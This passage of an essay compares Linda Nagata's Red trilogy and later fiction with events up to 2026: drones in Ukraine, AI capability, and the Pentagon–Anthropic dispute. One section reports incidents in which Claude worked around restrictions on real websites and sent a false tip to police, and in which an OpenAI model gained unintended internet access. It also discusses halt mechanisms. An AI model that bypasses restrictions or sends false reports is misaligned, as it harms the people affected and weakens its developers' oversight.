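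True considers the other side of this in a passage that Letson quotes. She imagines machine armies fighting with no soldiers on the field, "though vulnerable civilians will still be there," a "narcissistic leader" invading a weaker country without leaving any grieving parents at home, and a robotic private military company that anyone with money can hire. Her second example contains the usual reply to the objection, which is that a government has to explain soldiers' deaths to their families and neighbors, so starting a war is easier when only machines are at risk. Each war might then kill fewer of one side's soldiers, but there might be more wars and more dead civilians.

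These are a character's thoughts, but Nagata had said something similar in 2014. At the end of her answer to Lightspeed about desensitized handlers, she asked, "what of the rest of us?" She thought society's desensitization to its remote wars "should be a major concern as well," but she didn't claim that machines would cause more wars.

The trilogy creates a problem for this reply. Shelley's war goes on year after year with human soldiers, so grieving parents evidently haven't stopped it. If the very rich already control the government, public grief does little to restrain the war, and replacing Shelley with a robot would at least save him. It is plausible that casualties keep the war "low-level" and that it would grow without them, but Nagata never made that argument.

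True's third example is more convincing because it doesn't depend on voters. A private buyer has never needed public permission to start a fight, but he has needed people willing to do the fighting, and they can refuse, quit or talk to a reporter. A machine that follows orders removes that obstacle. It wouldn't hesitate as Valdez does when she protests that the sniper is a kid, though her hesitation could easily have got her killed.

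## How plausible she thought her scenarios were, and what has happened since

When Liptak asked Nagata to introduce *First Light* in November 2015, she called it "day-after-tomorrow fiction" and said she had extrapolated most of its technology from real research. That August, she had told the website SFRevu that science fiction ranges from hard science fiction to space fantasy, and that technology at the harder end is "more or less plausible." She meant that such things could happen, not that they would. When Lightspeed asked whether wars fought with remote handlers were likely, she said only that they were "a possibility."

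### Writing first and checking later

Nagata did little research before she began *First Light*. She told Liptak that she sketched a few general ideas, started writing, and planned to mark the places in the manuscript where she had questions. During the first draft she looked up just enough to keep going. She then did several rounds of checking, mostly online, and rewriting, and she said she couldn't have written the novel without the internet.

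She had firmer sources for the court-martial in *The Trials*. She took the procedure and the possible charges from the US government's *Manual for Courts-Martial*. To learn how people speak in a military courtroom, she read transcripts of the trial of Chelsea Manning, the Army analyst who gave secret files to WikiLeaks. The trial was under way while she wrote the opening of the book, and a nonprofit group had raised donations to pay for a stenographer. Manning's case was very different from the one Nagata had in mind, but she used it as a model for procedure and dialogue.

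Looking things up after choosing the story helps a writer get details right, but it is a weaker test of the premise. She will usually find out whether a device could work, but she is less likely to find out whether an army would pay for it or soldiers would put up with wearing it.

Nagata seldom identified the research she drew on. In September 2015 she recommended a *Foreign Policy* article by Tim Requarth about neural technologies and their use as weapons, and said it included "some of the ideas behind The Red." The article suggests that the mood-regulating skullcaps came from a field scientists were working in, though it can't have been her source because it came out more than two years after *First Light*.

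*Going Dark* was the hardest of the three books to keep plausible, because it had to raise the stakes without repeating the first two. Nagata refused to push the story past what she thought plausible, and she told Liptak that she was constantly re-plotting it as she wrote.

On October 19, 2015, two weeks before that novel came out, she held the question-and-answer session on Reddit. One reader asked whether she preferred writing about the far or near future. Nagata (2015), in *Reddit AMA*, replied that she used to alternate, probably because she got bored, but was now much more interested in the near future. Technology was advancing so quickly, she wrote, that writers could find "amazing story worlds" without setting their books in the distant future.

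That remark is about where a novelist can find material and contains no estimate of when any particular technology will arrive. The preference also did not last. Since *The Last Good Man*, she has published one near-future novel and four set thousands of years from now.

In March 2016 Nagata recommended an essay by James Wallace Harris on how the idea of "cutting edge" technology changes over time. Harris argued that writers who extrapolate from real science mustn't let older science fiction cloud their vision, and she called this "a very important point." It fits her impatience with the conscious, humanlike computer, an idea that was old in fiction long before real software was capable enough to worry about.

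### Comparing the novels with the news

Nagata sometimes pointed out links between her books and current events. On September 4, 2016, she recommended a USNI News article by Megan Eckstein about Marines training to fight drones and to fight without communications (Nagata, 2016). She saw "some intersections" with the trilogy, particularly the last action sequence in *Going Dark*, which had come out ten months earlier, but she didn't claim to have predicted anything. Both Nagata and the Marines had noticed that troops who depend on a network need a plan for losing it.

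Her post of October 30, 2016, "Persistent Technologies," is about equipment that stays in use after it seems out of date. She had read two articles on the subject. One began with the football coach Bill Belichick, who had angrily given up tablets during games because he found them undependable. It then discussed the security of paper voting records and of the antiquated software in some weapons systems. Nagata was "in total sympathy" with the last point, since she still wrote on a computer with an ancient version of Windows. The other article was about the U-2 spy plane, first built in 1955 and still flying with updated instruments. She thought writers of near-future fiction should remember that "not everything has to be shiny and new."

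Old equipment is hard to attack remotely if it isn't connected to a network. Once it is online, though, its age makes it more vulnerable, because attackers have had years to find flaws that the manufacturer no longer fixes.

That autumn she also recommended two nonfiction books on related subjects. She found Bruce Schneier's *Data and Goliath*, about government and corporate data collection, "utterly relevant" two years after its publication. She called Rosa Brooks's *How Everything Became War and the Military Became Everything* "well researched and well argued." Brooks, a law professor who had worked at the Pentagon, maintains that the law treats war and peace as opposites, although the United States now lives somewhere between them. This resembles the trilogy's perpetual, low-level war, but Brooks explains it without any planning by defense contractors. In her account, Congress cut civilian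 departments until only the military had the money to do their work.

### Strong AI since 2015

Nagata's remark that strong AI "still looks to be as far away as ever" appeared in early November 2015, about five weeks before OpenAI was founded. Whether the remark now looks wrong depends on what "strong AI" means. The philosopher John Searle introduced the term in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. Many people have since used it for any machine with the general abilities of a human. Nagata meant a conscious machine, which is closer to Searle's sense.

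In that sense, nobody can show that she was wrong. Researchers and philosophers still disagree about whether any AI system is conscious, and they have no accepted test for consciousness.

AI models have become much more capable. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning, in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Neither result settles whether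 the models are conscious.

If "strong AI" means human-level ability, Nagata's 2015 remark looks badly out of date. Her other category, systems that are "not conscious, but still very clever," has held up better, though she didn't suggest that such systems would make mathematical discoveries. She was describing how things looked at the time. She gave no date for strong AI and didn't say it would never come.

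### The Red and real systems that broke their limits

In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The paper reported that during tests and work inside the company, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases Claude met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

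OpenAI had a related problem when a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes changes the company made afterward. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

These incidents support one part of Nagata's premise, that software pursuing a goal can get past a barrier without anyone intending it to, and that whether it is conscious hardly matters to the people on the other side. But the Red is hidden, has no known maker, and steers events for years toward an end nobody can identify. Claude was working for a company that knew it was running, and Anthropic's report doesn't describe a long-term plan to influence society.

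The developers can also stop their systems. Their models run in identifiable data centers, and OpenAI says a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI stopped its most advanced work for eleven days and then resumed it. In Nagata's 2019 vignette, by contrast, the President's advisers can't remove the Red without tearing down the Cloud.

A halt order is useful only if somebody knows there is a reason to give one. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026) covered a July case in which Claude sent false information to a Philadelphia police website. The police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. A developer also loses control of a model when it publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone can copy them and run the model elsewhere. Such a model would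 be harder to get rid of and so a little more like the Red, but people would still know where it came from.

### Drones in Ukraine

The programmer Yevgeniy Brikman reviewed *The Last Good Man* in November 2025 and found it "fairly prescient." He wrote that much of the fighting in Ukraine involved technology similar to the book's, especially drones. He described the Red trilogy as largely about soldiers with robotic exoskeletons and brain implants, and thought the later novel's autonomous warfare now seemed more likely and, in many ways, more terrifying. But he thought Nagata raised the question of whether robots should be allowed to kill and then dropped it in favor of more action.

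He has a good case about equipment. Small drones, not powered exoskeletons, have transformed the war in Ukraine. The resemblance is weaker on autonomy. In 2025 a human pilot still flew most of the small attack drones, usually wearing goggles that showed video from the drone's camera. In the most common form of automation, the pilot chose a target and software steered the drone the rest of the way, even if jamming cut the connection.

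That limited autonomy can make a large difference. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar (2025) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that it raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. She also made clear that humans remained involved in decisions to attack. *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal article from September 2025, described a further step, in which soldiers assigned a target to a small group of drones and the drones coordinated the timing of the strikes among themselves. A person still had to approve the attack, so these weren't fully autonomous weapons.

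Soldiers also continued to hold trenches, move supplies, rescue the wounded, and launch and repair the drones. Some infantry stayed in forward positions for weeks because drones made relieving them dangerous. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. The operation made international news because it was unusual.

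"Codename: Delphi" may be closer to this war than either novel. Ukrainian officers in command posts watch live drone video and direct infantry by radio, much as Karin Larsen advises her squads. Nagata had told Lightspeed that such a system would need reliable and secure communications, and both armies have spent much of the war trying to disrupt each other's. One response has been to control drones through a long, thin fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. Nagata didn't predict these drones, but they are a good example of the persistent technology she wrote about in 2016, because armies were already steering missiles by wire during the Cold War.

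The resemblance is weakest in who does the fighting. Requisite Operations is a small company of veterans with expensive machines. The best-known private military company in Ukraine was Russia's Wagner Group, which recruited tens of thousands of prisoners and sent many of them to their deaths in infantry assaults on Bakhmut.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, disagreed over how the US military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Pentagon wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

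Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 2026). He supported partially autonomous weapons such as those in Ukraine and thought fully autonomous ones might eventually be necessary, but he didn't consider current AI reliable enough for them. On surveillance, he warned that AI could combine scattered, commercially available records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use Anthropic had ruled out, but it objected to a supplier deciding what the military could do. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

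Amodei's second concern is close to the subject of the Schneier book that Nagata recommended in 2016. In her trilogy, defense contractors use their influence over the government to keep wars going. The politics here are nearly the reverse, since a contractor tried to restrict the use of its own product and the government punished it.

### What she has said since 2020

A search found no comments by Nagata on generative AI, the drones in Ukraine or the Pentagon dispute. In the spring and summer of 2022, during the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion, she blogged about a new space novel, a delayed print edition and her orchids. Her posts from March 2024 to February 2026 are mostly newsletters and book recommendations. Little should be read into this, since in 2025 she described burnout, a "fallow period" in her writing, and a wish to keep politics out of her newsletter. She held another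 Reddit session in October 2020, which might be worth checking for remarks about AI.

Her most direct statement from these years is in a review of J.M. Berger's novel *Optimal*, which Nagata posted on January 9, 2021. In the book, an AI called the System guides everyone through the day with friendly prompts, and its rule has ended war and poverty. Nagata wrote that people's phones already connect them to a platform that "relies on surveillance, feedback, and manipulation." She thought the platform's clumsiness made it vulnerable to bad actors, and that political factions were using it to control what people saw as reality, eventually causing violence. She posted the review three days after the attack on the US Capitol but didn't mention the attack.

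In the review, Nagata accepted that AI "can surely help to optimize our lives," but she worried that dependence on it leaves people open to deception and exposes them to unexpected solutions from "the opaque, inhuman calculations of artificial intelligence." The Red needs only surveillance, feedback and manipulation to have power over people, and her worry is closer to that premise than anything she told her interviewers in 2015.

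She had returned to the subject in fiction a few months earlier with *Pacific Storm* (2020), about a Honolulu police captain who relies on HADAFA, an AI that observes people and predicts their behavior. HADAFA begins to malfunction as a hurricane approaches and the captain is trying to decide whether to trust a federal agent. Nagata (2021) wrote in *"Ride," a new short story* that another story set in the same world was about "climate change, AI, and social credit."

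In *Ride* (Nagata, 2021), a hotel worker named Jasmine gives a driverless taxi service a secret phrase she learned from a guest. The service then puts her in cars with people she shouldn't be riding with, including Steven Koga, the system's principal designer. Koga tells her that the rules are fixed and fair, and that her presence must be a mistake, which he'll track down in the logs. Unlike the Red's opponents, he has access to the records and authority over the system, but the system still surprises him.

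When *Issues* republished the story in 2025, Nagata added a note about how its efficient transit system might come about. She thought, a little cynically, that a disaster would most likely have to destroy the old system first. Driverless taxis had by then reached several American cities without such a disaster, but they shared the roads with ordinary cars. Nagata was talking about replacing a whole city's transport, so her cynicism is still reasonable.

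In January 2022 Nagata considered writing another story in the world of the Red. She gave her only general verdict on the older books three years later, in a newsletter she reposted on April 9, 2025. Saga Press had returned the rights to the trilogy, and she was selling the first volume at a discount. After looking through it again, she thought it had "held up almost too well over the years." She didn't say whether she meant the AI, the weapons or the politics. Politics is a fair guess, since she called the novel "very political" and "cynical" and had complained two weeks earlier about the "horror of the current political climate."

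### Resemblance and foresight

A novel can hold up well without its author having foreseen anything, partly because reviewers can choose which novel to compare with events. Nagata wrote a trilogy about enhanced soldiers and another book, *The Last Good Man*, about machines that replace them, and Brikman could choose the closer match after seeing the war. If exoskeletons had spread through the world's armies while drones proved easy to stop, a reviewer in 2025 might have praised the trilogy and found *The Last Good Man* less convincing. With thousands of science fiction novels to choose from, someone can always find one that resembles the news.

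Some resemblance is also likely because Nagata started from real research and current events, which gave her equipment a better chance of appearing than something entirely made up. The United States had been using armed drones since 2001, and Israel had developed the Harpy, a drone that finds and attacks radars without a pilot, before the end of the twentieth century. An attentive reader of defense news in 2017 could have expected more of both. To show unusual foresight, Nagata would have had to predict more than that reader could, such as how soon cheap drones would dominate a large war.

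Nagata never tried to predict the future. Her scenarios only had to be possible, so later events can't prove them false, and the Red is so loosely defined that almost any unexplained action by a computer could seem to confirm it. In a fair test, someone would list everything important in the novels before checking which parts came true, then count the failures along with the successes. The drones and the surveillance would do well, but the nuclear explosions across the United States and the infantry who wear skullcaps to control their moods would count as failures.
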